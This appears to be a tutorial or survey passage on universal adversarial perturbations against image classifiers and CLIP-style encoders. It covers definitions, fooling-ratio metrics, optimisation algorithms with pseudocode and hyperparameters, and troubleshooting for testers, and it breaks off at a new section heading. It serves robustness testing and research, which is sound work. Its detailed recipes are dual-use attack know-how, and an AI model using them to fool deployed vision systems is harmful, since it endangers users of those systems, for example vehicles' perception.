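# Universal adversarial perturbations and their effect on internal feature representations

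## What a universal perturbation is

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one small, fixed pattern of pixel changes that alters a model's output on most of the images it is added to. People usually don't notice the change. Whoever computes the pattern can add it to any new image without recomputing it. Researchers study UAPs as a security problem and to learn how neural networks represent images internally.

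The idea of a universal perturbation grew out of work on single images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely visible change, optimised separately for each image, could make a deep network misclassify it. Many of the altered images also misled networks with other designs or training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the direction of the change matters more than the image it starts from, so changes should carry over from image to image. Their simplest example was a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The signs of the classifier's weights give the most damaging change, with one pattern for every 3 and its negative for every 7. These changes raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in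 *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern that would work on natural photographs of every kind, and found one for each of the six deep classifiers they tried.

### From pixels to a label, or to an embedding

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. An image classifier passes this list through a series of layers, and each layer combines its inputs, using weights learned in training, into a new vector of activations. The activations at a given layer are the image's representation (or features) at that layer. Szegedy and colleagues write them as $\phi(x)$ for an image $x$. They also found that images which score high along a random direction in this space have as much in common as images which strongly activate a single unit. This is a good reason to measure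 damage to a representation by comparing whole vectors rather than single units.

The last layer turns the features into a logit vector, which has one raw score per class, or 1,000 scores for ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of this research. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) describes the last layer's weights for a class as a template, with a higher logit when the features match the template better. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to give probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest probability. The label changes only when another class's logit becomes the largest, so a perturbation can move the features a long way without changing the label.

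An encoder has no fixed list of classes. It outputs a vector, the embedding, and leaves the use of it to others. The best-known example here is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images with their accompanying texts. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs lie in the same space. To use it as a classifier, one embeds the names of the candidate classes as text and picks the name whose embedding is closest to the image's. "Closest" here means highest cosine similarity, which for two vectors $a$ and $b$ is

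$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores length, so a perturbation that only stretches an embedding has no effect on this measure unless it also changes the embedding's direction.

### The formal definition

Let $\mu$ be a distribution of images, $\hat k(x)$ the label a classifier gives to image $x$, and $v$ the pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ask for a $v$ that meets two conditions:

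$$\lVert v\rVert_p\le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq \hat k(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The first condition sets the budget, which most later work writes as $\varepsilon$. The subscript $p$ specifies the norm used to measure the pattern's size. With $p=\infty$, the norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, and with $p=2$, it is the Euclidean length of the whole pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed a maximum change of 10 on the 0–255 scale, or a Euclidean length of 2,000. Images in their test set average about 250 and 50,000 on these two measures, so either limit allows a pattern about 4% as large as the average image. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) gives 10/255 as the popular choice for pixels rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, which is equivalent to 10 on the 0–255 scale. *X-Transfer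 Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), a study of UAPs against CLIP, used 12/255, so its success rates are not comparable with those at 10/255 without a correction.

The second condition sets how often the pattern has to work. With $\delta=0.2$, the pattern must change the label of at least 80% of images. The condition ignores the true class of the image and allows any new label. Universality is defined for a particular image distribution $\mu$ and classifier $\hat k$, so a pattern that is universal for one classifier on holiday photographs may do nothing to X-rays, or to a different classifier.

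Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues show this for a linear unit, which outputs the weighted sum $w\cdot x$. Adding $\varepsilon$ to every input with a positive weight and subtracting it from every input with a negative one raises the output by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. The effect grows with $n$, which is over a hundred thousand here, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays fixed. Random noise has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added random patterns of Euclidean length 2,000 to images, only 10% of the labels assigned by a network called CaffeNet changed, compared with 85% for a universal pattern of the same length.

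An input-specific perturbation, by contrast, is a function of the image. Each $x$ gets its own $r(x)$, so each new image needs a new optimisation. The classic methods also require full knowledge of the model. An attacker without it can send trial images to the model and observe its outputs. Recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025) in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Once a UAP has been computed, someone with no expertise could apply it to new images without further computation or queries.

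That is the main reason for treating UAPs as a security matter. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a scenario in which an attacker fixes a patch to roadside infrastructure without knowing which model a passing car runs. NIST also records a universal attack that researchers found against a commercial malware detector from Cylance, so the weakness extends beyond images and laboratory models. Still, the evidence that criminals use optimised patterns is thin. NIST lists the Cylance case as a demonstration, not an attack in the wild, and a review of real attempts to evade a commercial phishing detector found that attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring. Zhang and colleagues add that a pattern that spoils images of every class has a practical drawback, because users can easily notice it.

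### Access, surrogates and victims

An attack's apparent strength depends on what the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the architecture and the training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the weights. Testers deliberately make the strong assumption of white-box access to see how the model holds up in the worst case.

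Optimising a UAP requires gradients, the rates at which a model's output changes with each pixel, and computing them requires white-box access to the model. The model used to make the pattern is called the surrogate, and the model it is tested on is called the victim. The test is white-box if the two are the same; otherwise it measures transferability, which is how much of the effect survives on a model that wasn't used to make the pattern. Huang and colleagues, for instance, drew on pools of up to 64 surrogate encoders and kept every victim out of the pools.

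The term "black-box" includes attacks between models that have a lot in common. Two classifiers trained on ImageNet share their training images and list of classes, even if their architectures differ greatly. Successful transfer between them is therefore weaker evidence that a perturbation would fool an unknown commercial system than transfer between models that share neither.

### Fooling ratio, and why it is not error rate

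The standard score for a UAP is the fooling ratio, the share of test images whose predicted label changes when the UAP is added. It estimates the probability in the second condition above. For a transfer test, *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) computes the ratio by comparing the victim model's label for each altered image with its own label for the clean one.

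Nothing in this refers to the correct answer. Take four images and a pattern that tends to push images towards the label "bird":

| True class | Label before | Label after | Counts as fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | Bird | Yes |
| Dog | Dog | Dog | No |
| Bird | Cat | Bird | Yes |
| Ship | Car | Bird | Yes |

Three of the four labels changed, so the fooling ratio is 75%. But the classifier got two images wrong both before and after the perturbation, so its error rate stayed at 50%. The bird photograph's label changed from wrong to right, which still counts as a success for the attack, and the ship's changed from one wrong label to another.

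The fooling ratio and the error rate under attack differ by at most the clean error rate. A correctly classified image counts toward both numbers if the perturbation changes its label and toward neither otherwise, so only images that were misclassified to begin with can make the two differ. The difference is small for a classifier that is wrong on 5% of clean images but can be large for one that is wrong on 30%, so comparing the fooling ratios of a weak model and a strong one can mislead.

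Some authors avoid the problem by counting only images that the model classified correctly at first. Mopuri and colleagues evaluated on 10,000 such images. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on radar target recognition, includes this restriction in its definition of "fooling rate", so the term can refer to different quantities in different papers. On the four images above, the *SAIPAS* version gives 50%, because the model misclassified one of the two images it had classified correctly at first. Because CLIP is also used for retrieval and captioning, which have no single label to flip, Huang and colleagues instead report the relative fall in performance, $(s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{adv}})/s_{\text{clean}}$, where $s$ is the usual score for the task. With accuracy as the score, this is zero for the four images.

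Mopuri and colleagues also criticized the fooling ratio for treating all label changes alike. Mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as much as mistaking a dog for a lorry. One of their alternatives counts an attack as successful only if the original label falls out of the model's top $K$ predictions. This distinguishes attacks with similar fooling ratios. DeepFool, an input-specific method that searches for the smallest change sufficient to alter the label, never pushed the original label below third place, whereas the universal pattern of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues often pushed it much further down. An input-specific attack with the same budget of 10 was even more effective by this measure, as one would expect of a perturbation tailored to a single image.

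When the attacker wants one particular label $t$, the targeted fooling ratio measures success as the share of altered images that the model assigns to $t$. This overstates the attack's success because it includes images that were already labelled $t$, which add about 0.1 percentage points with 1,000 equally common classes and can add 10 percentage points with ten classes.

### Contrastive training

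Many of the objectives for making UAPs borrow the loss functions that trained the encoders in the first place and run them backwards, so the forward version needs explaining. Contrastive training teaches an encoder by comparison. It takes one sample as the anchor, pairs it with a positive that belongs with it (say, a second crop of the same photograph), and sets both against a number of negatives, usually other samples picked at random. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, gave the standard loss its name, InfoNCE. They scored pairs with a learned function. The form now common, which appears for example in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), uses cosine similarity:

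$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(a,b_0)/\tau)}{\sum_{i=0}^{K}\exp(\cos(a,b_i)/\tau)} .$$

Here $a$ is the embedding of the anchor, $b_0$ that of the positive, and $b_1,\dots,b_K$ those of the negatives. Training averages the loss over many anchors. The fraction is a softmax over $K+1$ candidates, so the loss is low when the encoder makes the positive easy to distinguish from the negatives. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the softmax.

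Suppose there are three negatives and $\tau=0.1$. If the anchor has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its positive and 0.2 with each negative, the fraction is about 0.993 and the loss is about 0.007. If a perturbation turns the anchor so that its similarity is 0.2 with its positive and 0.8 with one of the negatives, the fraction drops to about 0.0025 and the loss rises to 6.0. At $\tau=1$, the loss before the perturbation would be 0.97, and the perturbation would increase it much less.

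CLIP's loss applies this to images and texts. From a batch of $N$ matching pairs one can form $N^2$ pairings, of which $N$ are real and $N^2-N$ are wrong. Write $s_{jk}$ for the cosine similarity of image $j$ and text $k$, divided by $\tau$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{jk}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{kj}}}\right].$$

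The first term is for matching image $j$ to its text, and the second is for matching text $j$ to its image. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. They also let training adjust $\tau$, starting from 0.07. Training produces feature alignment, meaning that the embeddings of each image and its caption point in similar directions.

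Training changes the weights to lower this loss on fixed images, while the maker of a UAP keeps the weights fixed and changes the pattern to raise this loss or a similar one. Huang and colleagues use about the simplest objective of this kind. They leave out negatives and text, and lower the average cosine similarity between an image's embeddings with and without the pattern.

### The order of work in a test

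To test a model against UAPs, a tester first sets the perturbation budget, since every later result depends on it. The tester then chooses whether the pattern should flip the label, disturb the features at some layer, or break the match between image and text. Finally, the tester optimises the pattern on a surrogate model and scores it on images not used in the optimisation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, for example, computed patterns from 10,000 training images and scored them on 50,000 others.

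The tester then compares the representations of clean and altered images, which can reveal damage that doesn't show in the predicted label, and tests the same pattern on models with other architectures. Last, the tester evaluates the defence, using a new pattern optimised against the defended model. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences after weak tests, only for stronger attacks to break them.

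## Optimising one perturbation over many images

An input-specific attack has to fool the model on only one image, so its optimiser can follow that image's gradient. A UAP uses one pattern for thousands of images, and a change to the pattern that fools the model on one image can make another image harder to misclassify. UAP methods differ mainly in how they handle this conflict.

### The original loop

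Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their pattern $v$ one image at a time. Their algorithm starts from $v=0$ and works through a set $X$ of training images:

1. Take the next image $x_i$ and compare the classifier's labels for $x_i$ and $x_i+v$. If they differ, go on to the next image.
2. If they are the same, find the smallest extra push $\Delta v_i$, by Euclidean length, that takes $x_i+v$ over a decision boundary, meaning a surface where the label changes.
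3. Add $\Delta v_i$ to $v$.
4. Project the sum back to the budget, by replacing it with the nearest pattern that satisfies $\lVert v\rVert_p\le\xi$.
5. After a full pass, compute the fooling ratio on $X$. Stop if it has reached the target $1-\delta$, and otherwise start another pass.

Step 2 has no exact solution for a deep network, so the algorithm uses DeepFool, which treats the network as linear around the current point. Let $f_k$ be the logit of class $k$ and $c$ the current label. For each other class $k$, DeepFool computes the gap $f_k-f_c$ and its gradient $w_k=\nabla f_k-\nabla f_c$. The boundary with class $k$ lies at a distance of about $|f_k-f_c|/\lVert w_k\rVert_2$. DeepFool picks the nearest boundary and moves that distance along its $w_k$. The projection in step 4 clips every number in the pattern to the range from $-\xi$ to $\xi$ if the norm limits the change per pixel, or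 shrinks the whole pattern if the norm limits its Euclidean length.

The networks in the test were all convolutional, which means that they apply small learned filters across the image. With a maximum change of 10 out of 255 and ten training images from each ImageNet class, the results were:

| Network | Fooling ratio on the 10,000 training images | Fooling ratio on 50,000 new images |
|---|---|---|
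| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% |

The two columns differ by less than two percentage points, so the patterns hardly overfitted to their training images. A pattern computed from just 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. The ranking of the networks changes with the perturbation budget. Under the Euclidean budget of 2,000, VGG-16 was the most vulnerable of the six, fooled on 90.3% of images.

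A network has many UAPs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared five for GoogLeNet, each computed from a different shuffle of the training images, and found a cosine similarity of at most 0.1 between any two.

### Four images and a linear classifier

A small example shows where the difficulty lies. Take images with three pixels and a classifier that computes the score $w\cdot x$ with $w=(0.5,-0.25,0.25)$. It gives label A to positive scores and label B to negative ones. The budget is 0.1 per pixel. As with any linear classifier, the signs of the weights give the most damaging pattern. The one that lowers the score furthest is $v=(-0.1,\,0.1,\,-0.1)$, which changes every score by

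$$w\cdot v=-0.05-0.025-0.025=-0.1 .$$

| Image | Clean score | Score with $v$ | Score with $-v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.04 | −0.06 | +0.14 |
| 2 | +0.08 | −0.02 | +0.18 |
| 3 | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| 4 | −0.05 | −0.15 | +0.05 |

The pattern $v$ flips images 1 and 2, a fooling ratio of 50%, and moves image 4 further into class B. The opposite pattern, $-v$, flips only image 4. No single pattern can exceed 50%, because it shifts all four scores by the same amount. An input-specific attack could reach 75% by using $v$ on images 1 and 2 and $-v$ on image 4, but neither pattern can flip image 3.

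The gradients conflict in the same way. Images 1 to 3 move closer to the boundary along $-w$, and image 4 does so along $+w$. The average of these four directions is $-w/2$, which moves images 1 to 3 closer to the boundary and image 4 further away. If two images lay on each side, the average would be zero and the optimiser would have no direction in which to step.

The classifier gives label B to three of the four altered images, including the one that already had it. Something similar happens in deep networks, even though they aren't linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added a UAP to GoogLeNet's inputs and recorded the most common new label for each ImageNet class. The classes fell into separate groups, and within each group most classes moved to the same label. The algorithm doesn't select these labels in advance. The researchers called them dominant labels and suggested that they occupy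 large regions of image space.

Even on this example, the original loop never reaches a target of 50% at the end of a pass if it takes the images in order, so it never stops. The pushes for the first three images bring $v$ to $(-0.1,0.1,-0.1)$, the best possible pattern. But image 4 still has its old label, so the loop adds a push of about $(0.2,-0.1,0.1)$, which leaves $v$ at about $(0.1,0,0)$. This flips image 4 but returns images 1 and 2 to class A. Every later pass ends in the same place, although $v$ reaches a 50% pattern during each one. If image 4 comes first, one pass is enough.

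The loop is still in use. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detection systems, shuffles the data before every pass and stops after a set number of passes. It replaces the search for the smallest push with a gradient step of fixed length.

### Averaging the gradients

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, criticised the loop because it is slow and has no guarantee of converging. They replaced it with an ordinary optimisation problem:

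$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(x_i+v).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss used to train the classifier, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. The fooling ratio is unsuitable as an objective because it is based on a count, so a tiny change to $v$ normally leaves it unchanged and the gradient is zero. Each step of the new method draws a random minibatch of images, averages their gradients, moves $v$ in the direction that increases the loss, and projects it back to within the allowed size.

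Shafahi and colleagues compared the original loop with the new averaged-gradient method, giving each ten passes over the same 5,000 images. On new images, the accuracy of Inception-V1, a GoogLeNet-type network, fell from 69.7% to 40.7% with the loop and to 19.8% with averaged gradients. The loop took 9,856 seconds and the averaged-gradient method took 482. On VGG-16, accuracy was 36.0% with the loop and 22.5% with averaged gradients, and the new method was about six times as fast.

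The update rule also affects how much the perturbation lowers accuracy. Plain gradient ascent moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient, while a signed step, $v\leftarrow v+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, moves every pixel by the same amount $\alpha$. Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, divides a running average of each pixel's gradient by its recent typical size, which also evens out the steps. Shafahi and colleagues compared these rules on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 out of 255. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on clean images to 42.6% with plain ascent, 13.8% with signed steps and 13.3% with Adam. Plain ascent with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, reached 13.1%, but signed steps and Adam converged faster and were less sensitive to the step size.

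Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a pattern could in principle maximise the average loss by making the classifier extremely wrong about a single image. The same researchers therefore capped each image's loss at a value $\beta$. On the Inception-V3 network, a cap of 9 gave a stronger attack than no cap. A loss of 9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.0001 for the correct label, so the cap affects only extreme cases.

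Some methods don't use stepwise gradient ascent. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) studies neural networks that recover messages from noisy signals. It includes a method that computes one gradient per sample and derives a universal direction from the gradients' second-moment matrix in closed form, which avoids repeated passes over the data. But the matrix is the same for $g$ and $-g$, so it doesn't capture the disagreement between images 1 and 4 above, and the attacker has to choose the sign separately. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) uses an evolutionary search, which varies candidate patterns and selects among them, though researchers have rarely tried such methods for UAPs.

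### Pseudocode, rescaling and clipping

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, reduced the minibatch method to a few lines:

```
v ← 0
repeat I times:
    B ← m images, drawn at random from the data
    g ← average over B of the gradient of the loss with respect to v
    v ← Adam update of v, using g
    v ← ε · v / ‖v‖_p
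return v
```

They ran 1,000 iterations with 32 images each and a learning rate of 0.005, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Adam minimises the loss here.

The last line of the loop in their pseudocode is commented "norm projection", but under a per-pixel limit it rescales the pattern so that its largest entry has magnitude exactly $\varepsilon$, whereas the projection in the original algorithm clips each entry to the limit. Suppose $\varepsilon=10$. If an update gives $(12,6,-3)$, rescaling produces $(10,5,-2.5)$ and clipping produces $(10,6,-3)$. If the update gives $(4,2,-1)$, rescaling enlarges it to $(10,5,-2.5)$ and clipping leaves it unchanged. Rescaling therefore keeps the pattern's direction and always brings at least one pixel to the limit, while clipping can change the direction but lets any number of pixels reach the limit. Under a Euclidean limit, rescaling and projection give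 the same result whenever the pattern's norm exceeds the limit.

Rescaling can flip fewer images than clipping. In the linear example, plain gradient steps followed by rescaling can only produce multiples of $w$, so they end at $(-0.1,0.05,-0.05)$. That shifts the scores by −0.075, which leaves image 2 at +0.005, still in class A. With clipping, the same steps eventually reach $(-0.1,0.1,-0.1)$ and flip it. Adam largely avoids the problem because it moves the three pixels by nearly equal amounts from the start. If plain gradient steps replace Adam, clipping should therefore replace rescaling. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) used Adam with clipping, which is the safer combination.

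### The choice of loss

Zhang, Benz and colleagues wanted patterns that push images into a chosen class $t$. Writing $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$ on the altered image, they minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_t=\max\Big(\max_{k\neq t}z_k-z_t,\;-\kappa\Big).$$

The first term is the strongest rival class's logit minus the target's. It is positive until the image is classified as $t$ and negative afterwards. Once the target leads by $\kappa$, the loss is flat and the image contributes no gradient, so only images that have not reached this margin determine the next step. In a second version, the rival's logit is still used to determine when the clamp applies but contributes no gradient, so each update aims only to raise $z_t$. For untargeted patterns, the loss is $\max(z_y-\max_{k\neq y}z_k,\,-\kappa)$, where $y$ is the correct class.

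They found that plain cross-entropy gave lower fooling ratios, and attributed this to its use of the logits of all classes. In a targeted run, its gradient raises the target's logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's probability, so part of the small perturbation budget goes into suppressing other classes. For ResNet-152, with "sea lion" as the target, cross-entropy changed the label of 78.2% of images and the second clamped loss changed 81.3%. On AlexNet, the second clamped loss did worse than the first, moving 49.4% of images into the target class, against 57.6%.

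Untargeted cross-entropy has a different weakness, which is that it concentrates the optimisation on images the classifier already gets wrong. Its gradient with respect to the correct class's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier assigns to that class. An image that is still classified correctly with 99% confidence therefore has a weight of 0.01 in the average, while one whose correct-class probability the perturbation has already reduced to 1% has a weight of 0.99.

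*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* ran both losses through the same algorithm on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. Contrary to this reasoning, cross-entropy did better in untargeted attacks, averaging 94.2% against 88.3% for the clamped loss. The best result, 96.1%, came from minimising the cosine similarity between the clean and altered images' logit vectors, which needs no labels. The clamped loss was slightly ahead only in targeted attacks, by 78.1% to 76.6%. Cross-entropy may do better in untargeted attacks because continuing to push on already fooled images strengthens a pattern that later fools others, while the clamped loss stops too early.

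### Images from elsewhere

Zhang, Benz and colleagues compared the logits of images, UAPs and their sums, and concluded that images act like background noise to a UAP. If so, an attacker without the model's training data should be able to optimise a UAP on almost any varied photographs. They made targeted UAPs for eight classes using ImageNet itself and three unrelated collections: COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain everyday objects, and Places365, which contains scenes. The average targeted fooling ratios on GoogLeNet were 59.9%, 59.8%, 58.9% and 60.0% respectively. These averages differed by at most 1.1 percentage points, while the spread between target classes was five to eight points. White images and random noise did worse, so the background has to resemble photographs to some extent.

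For untargeted patterns, they held that the original training data was necessary, since their loss needs the correct class. The later *Comparative Evaluation* made untargeted patterns from COCO instead and concluded that the source of the images makes no significant difference. Its results support this for most losses, but not for the clamped one. The average fell from 96.1% to 95.6% with the cosine loss and from 94.2% to 93.3% with cross-entropy, but from 88.3% to 77.5% with the clamped loss. The cosine and cross-entropy losses are therefore better choices for a tester without the training data.

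### Conflicting gradients and overfitting

Averaging over a minibatch settles the conflict between images only within that batch. The next batch may pull the pattern in another direction, and Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, showed how signed steps make this worse. Take two successive gradients over four pixels:

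$$g_1=(-0.01,\;0.10,\;0.05,\;0.70),\qquad g_2=(1.00,\;0.02,\;0.30,\;-0.01).$$

The signs of the gradients add up to $(0,2,2,0)$. The first and last pixels don't move, even though they have by far the largest gradients, because the sign of a tiny gradient cancels the sign of each large one. Adding the gradients first gives $(0.99,0.12,0.35,0.69)$, and a single signed step then moves all four pixels in the right direction.

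Larger batches would also steady the gradient, but they raised the fooling ratio only up to a point, after which it fell. Liu and colleagues explain the fall by analogy with network training, where large batches tend to lead to sharp optima that fit the training data but generalise poorly.

Their method, stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), tries to keep the advantages of both. It takes a large batch of 250 images and draws small batches from it, ten images at a time for the deeper networks. After each small batch, it updates a temporary copy of the pattern with a signed step, for 100 steps. It then adds up the 100 gradients, discards the copy and applies one signed step to the real pattern. On VGG-16 this raised the fooling ratio from 93.5% to 98.0%. Keeping the temporary copy instead, with the same amount of computation, did clearly worse, so the extra computation doesn't explain the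 gain. But on GoogLeNet, SGA gave no improvement when the tested network was the one used to make the pattern (90.6% against 90.7%).

Overfitting is a separate problem. The optimiser maximises an average over the images it has, while the attacker cares about images it hasn't seen. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, make the training task harder than the real one. Their method, DM-UAP, solves

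$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta_i^*}(x_i^*+v),\,y_i\big),\qquad (\theta_i^*,x_i^*)=\arg\min_{\substack{\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert_2\le\rho\\ \lVert x'-x_i\rVert_2\le r}}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta'}(x'),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner problem looks for nearby weights $\theta^*$ and a nearby image $x^*$ that make the model as sure as possible of its original label $y_i$. The pattern then has to defeat this strengthened pair. A separate model for each image would take too much memory, so each minibatch of 125 images shares one:

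1. Start from the original weights and take ten steps that lower the loss on the clean images.
2. With these new weights fixed, take ten steps that alter the images to lower the loss further.
3. Update the pattern with Adam to raise the loss, and clip it to the budget.
4. Discard the altered weights and images.

The radii $\rho$ and $r$ start small and grow with each of the 20 passes, so the pattern is optimised against weaker opposition first. This schedule helped considerably. Alternating between the first two steps did worse than leaving out both, so their order also matters. The researchers' explanation is that the weights should adapt to real images rather than artificial ones.

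Their experiments compare the main methods under the same conditions. The figures below are averages over AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, each tested with a pattern made on that network. AT-UAP is an earlier method that alters the images but not the weights.

| Method | 500 training images | 10,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Original loop | 27.1% | 69.4% |
| Averaged gradients, signed steps | 60.4% | 91.7% |
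| SGA | 77.9% | 94.5% |
| AT-UAP | 86.6% | 94.7% |
| DM-UAP | 92.3% | 95.9% |

With 10,000 images, DM-UAP's lead is about one percentage point, and even that is doubtful, because Liu and colleagues report an average of 95.93% for SGA with momentum on the same five networks, compared with 95.92% for DM-UAP. The lead is clearer with 500 images, at 14 points over SGA and almost six over AT-UAP. DM-UAP's average gain over SGA is 12.1 points when tests on networks not used to make the pattern are also included. The figures for the older methods look reliable, since Liu and colleagues had found similar averages with 500 images, 78.6% for SGA and 63.0% for averaged gradients. DM-UAP is also slower, taking 2 hours 21 minutes on VGG-16, compared with 1 hour 29 minutes for SGA and 28 minutes for simple averaging.

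A simpler method may be enough when data is scarce. Ye and colleagues optimised a perturbation on only 32 images, using random rotations and flips to prevent overfitting. Their loss lowers the cosine similarity between clean and altered features in the last hidden layer. The perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 97.2% of new images and ResNet-152 on 88.6%. An older cosine loss on the logits did almost as well with the same 32 images, reaching 96.5% and 87.2%. DM-UAP, which uses cross-entropy, reached 83.9% on ResNet-152 with 500 images. The studies had different settings, but the comparison suggests that the poor results with few images come partly from the loss.

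Optimising one pattern on several models at once also creates conflict. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that surrogate models with very different gradients work against each other, while those with nearly identical gradients add little variety. It recommends choosing models between these extremes and adjusting their gradients to remove the remaining conflict.

### Training a generator instead

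Some methods train a generator network to produce the pattern instead of optimising its pixels directly. The generator takes a random vector and outputs a pattern, which the method scales to the budget and adds to a batch of images. The loss on these images is then used to update the generator's weights. An early example is GAP (generative adversarial perturbations). Another method, NAG, adds a loss term that rewards patterns for changing the same image's features in different ways. Once trained, its generator can produce a new UAP from every random vector, which is useful to a tester who needs many.

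On current evidence, direct optimisation is the better choice for producing a single strong pattern. In experiments by Zhang, Xu and colleagues with 10,000 images, GAP averaged 81.9%, ten points below simple gradient averaging. With 500 images, GAP averaged 56.5% and gradient averaging 60.4%, but Liu and colleagues found GAP slightly ahead at that size, so neither method has a clear advantage there.

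*Comparative Evaluation* reports a higher average for generators (99.0%) than for direct optimisation (94.2%) under the same cross-entropy loss, but this is not evidence that generators find better fixed patterns. Its generators take the image as input and return a different pattern for each one. The survey counts them as universal because the trained generator is the same for all images, but they have the freedom of an input-specific attack. In the linear example, such a generator could use $v$ on image 1 and $-v$ on image 4.

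### Signs of a failed run

A weak UAP can mean a robust model or a bad optimisation, and a tester who confuses the two will overrate the model. Several symptoms point to the optimisation:

- The fooling ratio stays near the level of random noise. The usual causes are a loss with the wrong sign and a step size in the wrong units. A learning rate of 0.005 suits pixels between 0 and 1. On the 0–255 scale, with clipping, a pattern would need about 2,000 such steps to reach a budget of 10.
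- The loss keeps rising but the fooling ratio doesn't. A few images with enormous losses may dominate the average, and a cap on the loss per image prevents this.
- The pattern works on its training images and not on new ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw a gap of less than two points with 10,000 images, so a gap of ten or more suggests overfitting. More images help, as do rotations and flips, a cosine loss or DM-UAP.
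- Successive gradients have a low or negative cosine similarity and the fooling ratio jumps up and down. The batches are too small for signed steps. Larger batches, momentum or SGA should steady the run.
- Most pixels stay well below the limit. Plain gradient steps combined with rescaling have this effect, as the linear example shows, and so do signed steps that cancel.
- The pattern looks like shapeless noise. In the CIFAR-10 comparison of Shafahi and colleagues, the weak pattern from plain ascent was noisy, while the stronger ones had clear geometric structure. This sign is useful only for ordinary models, because networks trained to resist UAPs gave patterns with little structure even when the optimiser worked properly.
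- A targeted run changes many labels but seldom to the target. With the second clamped loss, Zhang, Benz and colleagues changed 90.5% of AlexNet's labels but sent only 49.4% of images to "sea lion". Another target or the other clamped loss may do better.
- A moderate average hides extremes. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports an average fooling ratio of 46% on VGG-16, with 77 classes below 20% and 37 above 80%. Some of this is unavoidable, since a pattern that pushes images towards a dominant label can't easily dislodge images that already have it. If the resistant classes have nothing to do with the dominant labels, it is worth starting again from a different random order of images.

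## Objectives that act on hidden layers, with little or no data

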